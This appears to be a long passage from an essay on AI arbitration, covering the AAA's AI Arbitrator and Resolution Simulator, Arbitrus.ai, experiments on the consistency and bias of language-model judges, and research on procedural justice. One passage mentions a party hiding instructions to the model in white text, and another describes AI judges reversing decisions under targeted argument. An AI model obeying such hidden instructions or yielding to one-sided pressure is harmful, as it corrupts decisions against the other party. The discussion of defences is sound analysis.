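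The American Arbitration Association's percentages also predate the tool's launch in November 2025. Its two-page summary from that October, *AI Arbitrator* (2025), cites "early testing" for savings of 20–25% in time and 35% or more in cost. The AAA was still giving essentially the same numbers in December 2026 for both commercial and construction cases, although it ties its early results to construction alone. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, projects wider ranges of 20–35% for time and 30–50% for cost. None of these figures seems to be based on a body of completed cases.

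The claim about cost is easier to believe, since $2,500 is a known price. If the 35–45% saving refers to the AAA's own charges, a comparable case would otherwise cost about $3,850 to $4,550. That figure would not include any savings on lawyers, who may well cost the tiler more than the arbitration.

For consumers, who pays matters more than the total fee. In Dana's case, the AAA's fees came to about $3,200 if the arbitrator worked four hours, and the AI process would cost roughly a fifth less. But she would have paid at most $225 of the $3,200, while the AI process charges the whole $2,500 to whoever files. The award can shift that cost afterwards, but it makes little sense to put up $2,500 to recover $1,900, so the AAA would have to split the fee differently before offering the tool to consumers.

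### Who has used it

By March 2026, four months after its launch, the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award. Quinn Emanuel attributes this partly to the requirement that both sides agree to use it, either in advance or once a dispute has arisen. No first award seems to have been publicly reported since. In December 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) listed 17 arbitrators for the tool, five prizes it had won and a nomination for another, but not how many cases had been filed or decided. AAA cases are confidential, so there could be an award that outsiders don't know about, but the AAA would normally advertise case numbers for a busy new service.

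The slow start isn't very surprising. Once a dispute has begun, a party that owes money often benefits from delay, and a quicker, cheaper process mostly helps the other side. Lawyers also have little reason to recommend a process with no track record when the ordinary one is available.

Consent in advance would fix this, and the Law360 article predicts that parties will start writing the AI option into their contracts, with the right to opt in or out once a case is filed. That seems fine between two construction companies. But if the AAA extends the tool to consumers, the company would write the clause, and a box ticked at checkout could replace the deliberate choice that the AAA now presents as a safeguard. At present the respondent can refuse when the case is filed, and a consumer version would need to give the same right to customers, who are usually the ones filing.

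Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive and a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, was the public face of the launch. She stepped down on 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*, and the chief development officer became interim lead. She joined Clio, a legal AI company, as general manager of its judiciary business, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*. Her departure has had no visible effect on the tool so far. The AAA was still promoting it in December, and has started an "ambassador" programme to examine AI in dispute resolution, according to Law360's *AAA Launches New Group To Navigate AI In Arbitration*. Two months is too short to tell whether an interim leader will support the tool as strongly.

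### The Resolution Simulator

The AAA hopes that its forecasting tool, the Resolution Simulator, will make parties less wary. The AAA, which announced the simulator in March, says it uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The user uploads the claims, any counterclaims, the evidence and the law, as in a real case, and corrects the software's list of issues. The simulator then produces an analysis with references to the record, followed by a simulated decision, according to the AAA's *Resolution Simulator*. LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026) reports that the AAA suggests using it to plan strategy, set a client's expectations or prepare for settlement talks.

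The result can only be as reliable as the user's account of the other side's case. If the tiler doesn't know that the contractor has photographs of damp under the tiles, the simulator can't take them into account. A user who uploads a weak version of the opposing argument will get a result that makes their own case look stronger than it is.

The AAA's simulator also helps the party with the time and money to rehearse, which the AAA may not have intended. Neither party sees the AI's analysis in a real case, but simulator users see both the analysis and the decision, from a system that reasons the same way. A contractor could therefore run a dispute through the simulator first and agree to the AI Arbitrator only if it won, or try several versions of its argument and submit the one that did best. Dechert already advises lawyers to write for the AI, with clear headings, exhibits in a logical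 order and short position statements, and suggests the simulator for a trial run. None of this is improper, and lawyers have always tried to work out what persuades a particular judge. If consumers ever face this system, they should at least get the simulator free.

### Arbitrus.ai and the case for letting the machine decide

Arbitrus.ai, by contrast, is meant to decide cases itself, according to a Legal Tech Monitor article published just before its launch. Its founders are Kimo Gandall, then a Harvard Law School student, the computer scientist Kenny McLaren and the lawyer Brian Potts.

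A case moves through notice, written argument, an exchange of evidence and a hearing, and the service promises a decision within three days of the final hearing. The hearing is entirely in writing, so nobody cross-examines a witness or argues aloud. Like the AAA's tool, the service appears to handle only two parties. For consumer claims under $75,000, the filing and closing fees are as low as $225. Dana could afford that, but not the commercial prices quoted earlier.

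The software first combines the votes of several prediction models, called a "voting ensemble", to determine the basic outcome. A large language model then writes the legal reasoning, and a separate system called Ra.ai checks the response. Humans also review the output, at least in the early period, so the product was initially less automatic than its marketing suggests. The founders tested it on 100 invented cases.

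The order of those layers matters for legitimacy. If the prediction models settle who wins before the language model starts to write, the reasons in the award played no part in the decision. Dana could read three persuasive pages on why the shop's written terms prevail, when she actually lost because her case statistically resembled others that shops had won. Human judges also sometimes decide first and find reasons afterwards, but they can change their minds if they can't find good reasons. The AAA's tool instead works from issues to analysis to a proposed result, so the analysis at least has a chance to affect the outcome.

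In the article on Judge.ai mentioned earlier, the founders and their co-author Jack Kieffaber, who had already proposed automating judges, make a mostly practical argument. They accept that the federal courts won't be automated overnight, and predict that the technology will instead "cut its teeth on the private market by automating arbitrations". They think arbitration is a good place to start because the Federal Arbitration Act lets parties choose their own decision-maker, and a machine can offer lower costs and more predictable results than a human. Whether courts would enforce such awards is a separate legal question. The founders also imagine an "Arbitration State", in which private automated systems handle a growing share of legal conflict.

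The argument for AI arbitration is fairly good between two businesses of similar size. If both would rather have a cheap answer this week than a careful one in six months, it's hard to see who is harmed. The argument is much weaker for consumer contracts, where only the company really chooses. Predictability is also worth more to a company with a thousand similar disputes than to a customer with one, and a system that is predictably wrong on some point will repeat the error in all thousand.

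### Outside the United States

Several arbitration bodies in other countries have issued guidelines on using AI, including the main institutions in Stockholm and Vienna, the Chinese body CIETAC and London's Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, according to Mayer Brown. Guidelines are a much smaller step than a tool that drafts awards. In Europe, a provider that wanted to copy the AAA would face the EU's AI Act. Akin points out that the act classes AI as high-risk if it helps apply the law to the facts in alternative dispute resolution as it would for a judge. Arbitrus.ai's founders have looked to Latin America, where they say they have introduced the product to large institutions, including Lima's bar association.

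## How reliable and consistent are AI decisions on disputes?

No awards from the AAA's AI Arbitrator are public, so the evidence on how AI decides disputes comes from experiments in which researchers give cases to language models and compare the answers. One experiment used small claims by customers against a company, much like Dana's.

### Ninety-nine complaints against a crypto exchange

Lemon, a cryptocurrency exchange in Latin America, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, an online platform where a panel of jurors drawn at random from its community decides them. The complaints concern unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes how Kleros researchers had language models decide 99 of these cases, using the same rules as the human jurors.

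The company won most cases with both models, but ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14. The human jurors' results were closer to Claude's, though the researchers give no exact figure.

The researchers then gave the same 99 cases to the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, which reached the same result as Opus 4.7 in 88 of them. Of the 11 results that changed, ten went from the customer to the company and one went the other way. Customer wins fell from 14 to five. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would happen only about 1.2% of the time (24 of 2,048 possible sequences), so the new version was very probably less likely to rule for customers.

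The two versions of Claude agreed in 89% of the 99 cases, mostly because both found for Lemon in nearly every case. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 AI judges on about 541,000 judgments, makes the general point that raw agreement overstates how well a judge can tell cases apart because it doesn't account for chance. One version of Claude found for the customer in 14 cases and the other in five. If they had picked those cases at random, they would still have agreed on about 81 of the 99. Both found for the customer in only four of the 15 cases where at least one did.

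The researchers read the models' reasoning in the cases that changed and found that the changes consistently came from Opus 4.8 applying a stricter burden of proof. It required customers to prove their claims from the documents submitted, and it read unclear contract terms in the company's favour. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced nothing to show that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong evidence of fraud. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still hadn't proved Lemon was at fault, since a data breach elsewhere could explain the charge.

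Both answers are defensible. Claimants usually do have to prove their case, and some arbitrators would agree with Opus 4.8. Others would ask why a customer should lose for lack of a record that only Lemon could have. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge can't refuse to decide because the matter is unclear. Burden-of-proof rules, which are often complex and unwritten, settle such cases. Claims about AI systems will often depend on these rules, because the company has the logs. Dana would probably win under either version if she kept her screenshot. Without it, she might win under Opus 4.7 and lose under Opus 4.8.

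Lemon's disputes and the decision rules were the same in both runs and only the model changed, so a company has reason to care which model its contract names. Caputo (2026) proposes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that a US government agency should have to go through a formal process when it updates an AI system so much that it in effect amends the rule the system applies. The move from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 looks like a good candidate for that process.

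Three people from Kleros wrote the article: Federico Ast, its founder and chief executive; William George, its research director; and Robert Dean, who sits on its supervisory board. Kleros resolves disputes with panels of jurors, and the article recommends panels of AI models, so the conclusion suits the company. But they have published the data, so anyone can check the counts. They don't report running any model more than once, so some of the 11 changes may be random. However, random changes would tend to cancel out, and these mostly went one way.

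Models also differ widely on contract questions outside crypto. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes up and they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The models were advising one party rather than ruling between two, but a model that leans so strongly one way might well do the same when ruling on a contract dispute.

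### Tests on cases that divided real judges

Many disputes have no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to say which model got more of Lemon's cases right. Some researchers have therefore used court cases in which the judges disagreed, and tested whether a model at least gives consistent answers.

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from US federal appeals that split the judges two to one. They changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the cases, then asked three models each question 20 times apiece, with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 named different winners for the same question in 10.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them,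 only differences in how the model weighed the arguments.

The three models agreed with the court's actual result between 46% and 54% of the time, about the same as a coin flip. This is partly because the cases divided the judges too, but a judge picked at random from those panels would still have matched the result 67% of the time.

Those models date from 2024. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Given only the facts and the legal question, the large commercial models gave their most common answer 89% to 97% of the time. But when they added arguments from both sides and then reversed the order of the parties, the winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1 and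 16% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It changed in 58% of trials for GPT-5 nano, a small model on its lowest reasoning setting.

The order of the parties has no legal significance, so even 11% is a lot. But these cases are deliberately hard, and decisions on a routine claim about a late refund should be much more stable. A provider could also run every case in both orders and send it to a human whenever the results differ, which would cost very little.

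Wording also matters, because two customers with the same complaint will describe it differently. In *Not ready for the bench* (2025), the law professor Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to language models, each paraphrased 2,000 ways. He was extending a test by two scholars who had used 20 paraphrases of each question and had suggested that models could make contract interpretation cheaper and more consistent. Choi found the models unreliable when the wording varied, in ways that differed from one model to another. The paper also reports that the format of a question can change the answer, and that the models' readings match ordinary people's judgments only weakly.

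### Models that follow the rules too well

The best-known direct comparison with human judges found a different problem, which is that GPT-4o and the judges responded to different features of a case. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated on GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, in versions that varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent closely and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. The federal judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

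The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports further experiments that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. One asked which state's or country's law should govern a complicated case, a question with a right answer. Human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made errors of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

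Posner doubts that strict rule-following is purely a strength. He asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Ignoring sympathy is fair in one sense, since two customers with the same claim should get the same result even if one has a sadder story. But a strict reader of rules would probably start with the shop's written terms, which Dana accepted, and give less weight to the chatbot's conflicting statement. Companies write those terms, so strict rule-following could favour them even if the model is unbiased.

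*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four leading models on every argued merits case in the US Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance. Forecasts can be checked against the court's actual decisions, but an arbitrator that guesses what nine particular judges would do isn't much help in a dispute over a laptop.

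### What a provider could measure

Parts of an award have right answers that anyone can check, such as the arithmetic, whether a quoted clause is in the contract, and whether a cited case exists and is relevant. For the judgment itself, a provider could measure how often the AI agrees with experienced arbitrators who decide the same past cases independently, and how often those arbitrators agree with each other. It could also repeat each case, reword it and reverse the parties, and count how often the winner changes.

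The provider could also measure whether it treats different claimants equally. It could take a real file, change only the customer's name, rewrite the submission in clumsy English, or remove the signs that a lawyer wrote it, and see whether the decision changes. Posner and Saran's experiment similarly varied how sympathetic the defendant was and held everything else fixed. For AI harms, a useful variation would be to remove the company's records from the file and see which side the missing evidence hurts.

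A system that fails these tests has a serious problem, and people can apply them without agreeing on who should have won. But passing them doesn't show that the decisions are good, because a program that always ruled for the company would give the same decision however a case was worded.

### Arbitrus's test of itself

Gandall and colleagues report that Arbitrus.ai's makers tested their product on 100 invented disputes. A language model wrote the arguments for both sides, the system decided, and members of the team graded each award by hand. They found no invented facts or cases, no questions left unanswered, and two awards with citations that didn't fit the dispute.

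The team did not grade whether the right side won, explaining that finding the best answer to a legal question would take much more research and may be impossible. That is fair, but it leaves the most interesting question unanswered. They recorded who won but not how much. The disputes were short, and neither party changed its case partway through. The team left deliberately misleading evidence to future studies.

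Even the grades the team did give look generous. In one award they reprint, an insurer had refused to pay for a fire, citing exclusions for poor maintenance and for wear and tear. The award supports the refusal with an Oregon case about whether a state guarantee fund had to cover an insolvent insurer's customers. That case has almost nothing to do with maintenance, yet this award isn't one of the two the team marked down.

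Respondents, the parties defending a claim, won 66 of the 100 cases, including ten of the 12 about insurance. The team concede that this could indicate structural bias but think it more likely that respondents tended to rely on law and claimants on fairness. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because a model made up both sides of every dispute and nobody knows how many cases the respondents should have won. A lean toward respondents would matter a good deal in consumer cases, where the respondent is nearly always the company.

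The team later responded to Choi's criticism in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber, 2025). Kieffaber agrees that language models are bad judges because their answers change with the wording, and argues for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into outcomes. Arbitrus uses one, and he reports that it was perfectly consistent in a small version of Choi's test. He also argues that consistency, with the ability to amend the rules, is the highest goal of judging in any legal system. That seems too strong, since a system can be consistently wrong.

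### How consistent are people?

AI should be compared with the human arbitrators it would assist or replace, and people are far from consistent. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) draws on 112,312 civil cases in US federal district courts and confirms that the courts assign cases to judges at random. It finds that the sources judges cited early in their careers help to predict their decisions, which would not happen if only the merits counted.

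Expert panels have the same problem outside courts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which compares 26 AI models with human examiners marking the same Thai bar-exam essays, notes that earlier research has repeatedly found that expert verdicts on subjective work vary with who sits on the panel. Parties to large commercial arbitrations know this and spend a lot of time and money choosing their arbitrators. Dana can't do that, because the AAA appoints hers.

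Nobody seems to have comparable figures for consumer arbitrators. Their awards are mostly confidential, and they don't decide each other's cases. I can only guess, but a leading AI model that isn't changed between cases is probably more consistent than a group of different arbitrators on routine claims decided on documents.

Human inconsistency does have the advantage of not affecting every customer at once. Some arbitrators are hard on customers and others are generous, so a harsh one affects only the customers assigned to them. Arbitrators also rarely all change their minds together. When Claude moved from one version to the next, every customer in the sample faced the stricter burden of proof at the same time.

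### Why several models may not help

The Kleros team's remedy is a panel of several models, perhaps dozens, since models are much cheaper than people. The idea goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and voters make mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows.

Suppose three models decide cases by majority vote, and each model gets 20% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, and the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%. The majority is wrong in 10.4% of cases, about half as often as one model. But if the models always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases, as often as one model.

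Real models fall in between. The middle column below shows the results if the models all give the same answer, right or wrong, in one case out of four and err independently in the rest.

| Panel | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three models | 10.4% | 12.8% | 20% |
| Nine models | 2.0% | 6.5% | 20% |

When models share some of their errors, a panel of three still removes a good part of the mistakes, but no panel, however large, can get its error rate below 5%. This assumption implies a correlation of 0.25 between any two models' errors, which is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.13 to 0.28 across groups of AI judges, and estimated that ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Mixing models from different companies, changing the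 prompts or retraining a model from a different random start did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judgments about how sentences relate to each other, and found that they provided only two to two and a half independent votes. It concludes that no way of weighting the votes could fix this.

Neither test used legal disputes, but there are signs of the same pattern in law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of questions, much more often than they agreed with the courts. That could mean they shared mistakes, although the summaries they read may also have favored one side. The questions on which a model's answer changed at random mostly differed from model to model. A panel should therefore remove much of the random variation but little of any bias the models share.

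The Lemon cases show how a panel can strengthen a lean. If ChatGPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had decided by majority vote, they would have found for the customer in at most seven of the 99 cases, half as many as Opus 4.7 did alone. The two versions of Claude agreed on a customer win in four cases, and ChatGPT's three customer wins could have added at most three more majorities. Whether the panel's result is better or worse depends on which cases the customers deserved to win, which can't be determined from the vote.

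### Submissions written to sway the model

Suttle and Lillis also measured how much the quality of the advocacy matters. Four models of varying ability wrote arguments for both sides of the 15 cases, and the researchers paired them at random so that the merits would even out. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on which model acted as judge, compared with the 50% expected if only the merits counted. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

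Good lawyers sway human judges too, which is one reason people pay for them. Some of the effect seems to come from better legal points as well as better prose, because advocates who had seen the arguments from the real case did slightly better in all eight comparisons. As with the Resolution Simulator, a company with thousands of disputes could rehearse far more than a customer with one. But Dana could have a good model draft her arguments almost for free, which might narrow the long-standing gap between people with lawyers and people without.

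A party could also hide instructions to the model in a document, for example in white text on a white page. This is cheating, and a provider can make it harder by reducing files to their visible text and showing each side exactly what the model received.

A bigger weakness may be that models change their decisions when someone argues with them afterward. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that AI judges comparing chatbot answers were very stable when researchers asked them again, but often reversed themselves in response to a targeted challenge. Suttle and Lillis found a similar pattern in law with some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, changed its decision in 11% of trials when it received an argument for the other side in a fresh conversation, and in 55% when the conversation also included its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 changed its decision slightly less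 often when the conversation included its earlier one, so the effect depends on how companies train each model.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) notes that most AI judges today give one answer and receive no reply, but it also considers appeals in which a person, or an AI acting for them, argues with the decision. In arbitration, the company would often be able to keep objecting for longer than the other party. A safer design would send any request to reconsider to a fresh copy of the model, along with the other side's reply. Suttle and Lillis found that hearing both sides largely removes a model's tendency to give in to whoever is speaking.

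### Reviewers who approve too readily

The AAA relies on a human arbitrator to catch the AI's mistakes. That should work for some errors, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert found nothing unsound in answers that contradicted each other. An arbitrator who reads one competent draft in favour of the shop cannot tell that the same software might have produced an equally competent one in favour of Dana. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that language models can produce persuasive, law-like writing without doing the legal reasoning it appears to contain. Posner makes the related point that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

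Reviewers miss simpler errors as well. Lawfare reports that two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material. One order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and indicated that the court had denied motions it had granted. Anyone comparing the draft with the case file could have caught these errors. Arbitrus's makers had a researcher check the description of each test case, yet the table of examples in their paper labels a dispute between two companies over confidential technology "Health Insurance Denial".

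These anecdotes don't show how often arbitrators would miss a bad draft. A provider could find out by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many its arbitrators catch. It could also ask arbitrators to write down a provisional view before they see the draft, or give them the best draft for each side instead of a single draft. Both would use up some of the time the software saves, so a provider that markets itself on speed may be slow to adopt them.

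## What makes people accept a decision that goes against them?

Every award has a loser, however accurate or consistent the arbitrator is. In the 1970s researchers began to study why losers accept some decisions and resist others, and found that people care a good deal about how a decision is made as well as about the result. The fairness of that process is called procedural justice. The AAA relies on this idea in designing its AI Arbitrator to make parties feel heard.

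### Control over the process and over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research with laboratory experiments, which they published as a book in 1975. They distinguished decision control, the power to shape the result directly, from process control, the power to shape the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. Two people who bargain with each other have both. In mediation, they give up some process control but can still refuse any deal. In a trial where each side presents its own case, they give up decision control but keep process control. They give up both when an inquisitor investigates the dispute and rules on it.

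Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of resolving them, described without words like "lawyer" and "judge". *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the field (MacCoun, 2005), reports that a strong majority thought the trial-like procedure was the fairest. Later researchers got the same result in European countries with inquisitorial courts, so the students probably weren't just choosing what they were used to.

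The procedure people think is fairest isn't always the most accurate one. In another of the experiments, advocates for each side gave the decision-maker a more lopsided set of facts than a neutral investigator did. Thibaut and Walker later proposed using inquisitors for disputes about the truth and trial-like procedures for conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that real cases divide so neatly, and Dana's case involves both, since what the chatbot told her is a question of fact and who should bear the loss is a conflict of interest. On the question of fact, an arbitrator who demands the shop's log would help her more than full control over presenting the evidence, because she doesn't have the log.

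Thibaut and Walker explained their findings by proposing that people want control over the process because it improves their chances of a good result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990. Students did a simulated work task, and the experimenter set their workload.

- One group had no say.
- Another group heard a tentative and demanding schedule, gave their views, and then got a schedule closer to what they wanted.
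- For the last group, the experimenter announced a schedule, said it was final, invited comments anyway, and then calmly repeated the decision.

The students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, but they also got an easier schedule, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of having a say. The students who spoke after the final decision couldn't gain anything by speaking, yet they still rated the procedure as fairer and felt more in control than the students who had no say. Psychologists call the chance to tell one's side "voice", and this experiment is strong evidence that people value it for more than its effect on the result.

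### What treatment signals about standing

The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation. People depend on groups and authorities that could neglect or cheat them, and they can't check every decision, so they look for signs of where they stand in how an authority treats them. According to *The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution* (Tyler, Huo and Lind, 1999), three aspects of treatment matter most: whether the authority is neutral, whether its motives seem trustworthy, and whether it treats people with respect. Voice matters for a similar reason, since listening to someone shows that they count. If an arbitrator's award never mentions Dana's screenshot, she may reasonably conclude that nobody took her seriously, even if the screenshot couldn't have changed the result.

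This account implies that fair treatment should matter less when people don't feel they belong to the same group as the authority, and MacCoun cites evidence for this. In studies of workplaces in the United States and Japan, fair treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group, and a favourable result mattered more in conflicts between groups. In a survey of union members, workers who thought their supervisors' procedures were fair were generally more willing to accept their decisions, except for workers who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society.

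A customer and an online shop have hardly any group in common beyond being subject to the same law. I therefore expect procedural justice to increase acceptance somewhat less in consumer arbitration than in the workplaces and courts where researchers have measured it, although these studies didn't test that.

### What real litigants did

In the 1980s New Jersey tried to free up its courts by sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to arbitration. Either side could reject the arbitrator's decision and insist on a trial. MacCoun, who helped to evaluate the programme, reports that cases ended up taking longer. Few of them would have gone to trial anyway, so arbitration mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. When researchers asked litigants for their reasons, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story highest, above winning or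 saving money. Cheap AI arbitration might similarly lead people to file claims that they would otherwise have settled or dropped.

Lind, MacCoun and colleagues (1989) then compared several procedures in *Perception of Justice*, a study by the research organisation RAND. They interviewed 286 people involved in fairly small personal injury cases, 122 of them in Fairfax County, Virginia, 90 in Prince George's County, Maryland, and 74 in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Some cases had ended in a trial, others in court-ordered arbitration, a settlement conference with a judge, or a private settlement.

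*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1990) reports that litigants thought trials and arbitration were fairer than private settlement, apparently because their cases got more respectful treatment. Their views had little to do with how much money changed hands, what the case cost or how long it took. They liked arbitration because it was dignified and careful, and they had little interest in informal or simplified procedures. Lind and colleagues concluded that courts shouldn't cut costs and delay at the expense of the qualities litigants care about more.

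The AAA promotes its AI Arbitrator largely on speed and cost, which hardly affected the ratings given by the litigants RAND interviewed. But those litigants already had a case in court. For someone with a $1,900 claim, the cost may determine whether they bring a case at all.

Lind, Kulik and colleagues (1993), in *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution*, studied what litigants did, which interviews can't show. Federal courts had sent their cases to arbitration, and each side could accept the award or reject it and go to trial. MacCoun reports that perceived procedural fairness predicted acceptance with a standardised coefficient of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the size of the award. This means that, for awards of the same size, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness predicted a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance. Companies also relied heavily on fairness,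 which is encouraging for a system that both sides have to accept.

This is probably the best evidence for the theory, because accepting an award meant giving up a trial. It is still only a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned litigants to fair or unfair hearings, and people who liked their award may have remembered the hearing as fairer. These litigants could also reject their awards, while Dana is bound by hers whatever she thinks of it. A provider that let losing customers reject an award would at least find out how many accept it.

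Tyler tried to separate cause from effect by surveying the same Chicago residents twice. How fair people thought the police and courts were in the first survey predicted whether they later obeyed the law, and this link was significantly stronger than the one from earlier obedience to later views. A later survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo shows why acceptance and compliance need separate measures. The coefficients below show how well three judgments about legal authorities predicted each.

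| Judgment | Accepting the decision | Complying with it |
|---|---|---|
| The authority was trustworthy | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| The authority treated me fairly | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| The outcome was fair | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Tyler and Huo explain that fear of force or punishment can make people comply. An arbitration provider that only counts how many awards losing parties obey would therefore learn little about whether those parties think the awards are legitimate.

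The political scientist James Gibson argued that the theory has cause and effect backwards, and that people see an institution's procedures as fair because they already regard it as legitimate. In a national survey, he found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy and 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but only an insignificant 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that their theory predicts this. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be about 0.42 × 0.15, or 0.06. MacCoun thinks causation almost surely runs both ways. An established court already has some trust, but a new AI arbitrator has little and would have to earn most of its legitimacy through its procedure.

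### How much the result matters

People care whether they win, but how much the result affects them depends partly on whether they think the procedure was fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's 1996 review of 45 studies, *An integrative framework*, found that the result matters most to people who think the procedure was unfair, and that a fair procedure matters most to people who got a bad result. They also note that a fair outcome does more for people's satisfaction with the decision, while a fair procedure does more for their opinion of the institution. After a fair procedure, Dana might still be angry about the laptop but think well of the AAA, which would benefit the AAA more than her.

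People also judge procedures by different standards before and after a dispute. Tyler and colleagues asked students how they would want to handle an imaginary conflict, and then how they felt about a real one. The coefficients in the table show how strongly each factor predicted whether they would use a procedure (before) or use it again (after).

| Students | Before: good result | Before: good treatment | After: good result | After: good treatment |
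|---|---|---|---|---|
| 774 in the US, Hong Kong and Germany | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 346 in the US and Japan | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The comparison isn't perfect, because the imaginary and real conflicts were different. In the smaller study, the real one was an encounter with a professor. A national survey of injured people avoided this problem by asking about the same injury at both stages. Among 305 people who had considered claiming compensation, the amount they expected predicted how far they pursued the claim. How they expected to be treated did not, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Among 223 who received money, how they were treated predicted their satisfaction with the process much better than the amount did.

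In an earlier article, Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) found that fairness best predicted both which procedure people preferred and how they felt afterwards. The conflict may come partly from how fairness was measured, since a general rating of a procedure's fairness could already reflect whether someone expects to win.

Tyler and colleagues think that people overestimate how self-interested they are, so they choose a procedure for its likely result and then find that they care how it treats them. MacCoun suggests, less flatteringly, that people stuck with a result may talk themselves into being content with it. If either explanation is right, asking customers in advance whether they would like an AI arbitrator would be a poor way to predict how the losers will feel, and relying on a ticked box at checkout would be an even worse one.

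Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) raise a more serious problem in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*. Most of this research measures whether people think a procedure was fair, but an institution can only change the procedure itself. The change has to make people see the procedure as fairer, and that has to make them more willing to accept the decision, so the total effect is the product of the two. For example, if a better procedure raised perceived fairness by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.4, acceptance would rise by only 0.12. By contrast, the outcome of the case affects acceptance directly and also affects how people see the procedure.

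Esaiasson and colleagues ran 28 experiments in Sweden, mostly on high school students, to test what makes people accept a decision. In some, students imagined that politicians, officials or voters had decided whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In others, the researchers gave each class about $290 and let it decide, using a randomly assigned procedure, whether to donate the money to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a celebration. Students' acceptance depended mainly on whether they got the result they wanted, and governments could do little to increase acceptance by improving the procedure. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* describes two survey experiments in which people also found decisions much more acceptable when they got the outcome they wanted.

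These were decisions about policies that affect many people, and most of the variations concerned who made the decision. An arbitrator ruling on one person's claim has far more opportunity to listen to that person or insult them. But Esaiasson and colleagues point out that many laboratory experiments on decisions about individuals also found that the result had a much larger effect than the procedure. I suspect a better procedure does make losers more willing to accept an award, but by much less than the 0.47 from the federal arbitration study suggests.

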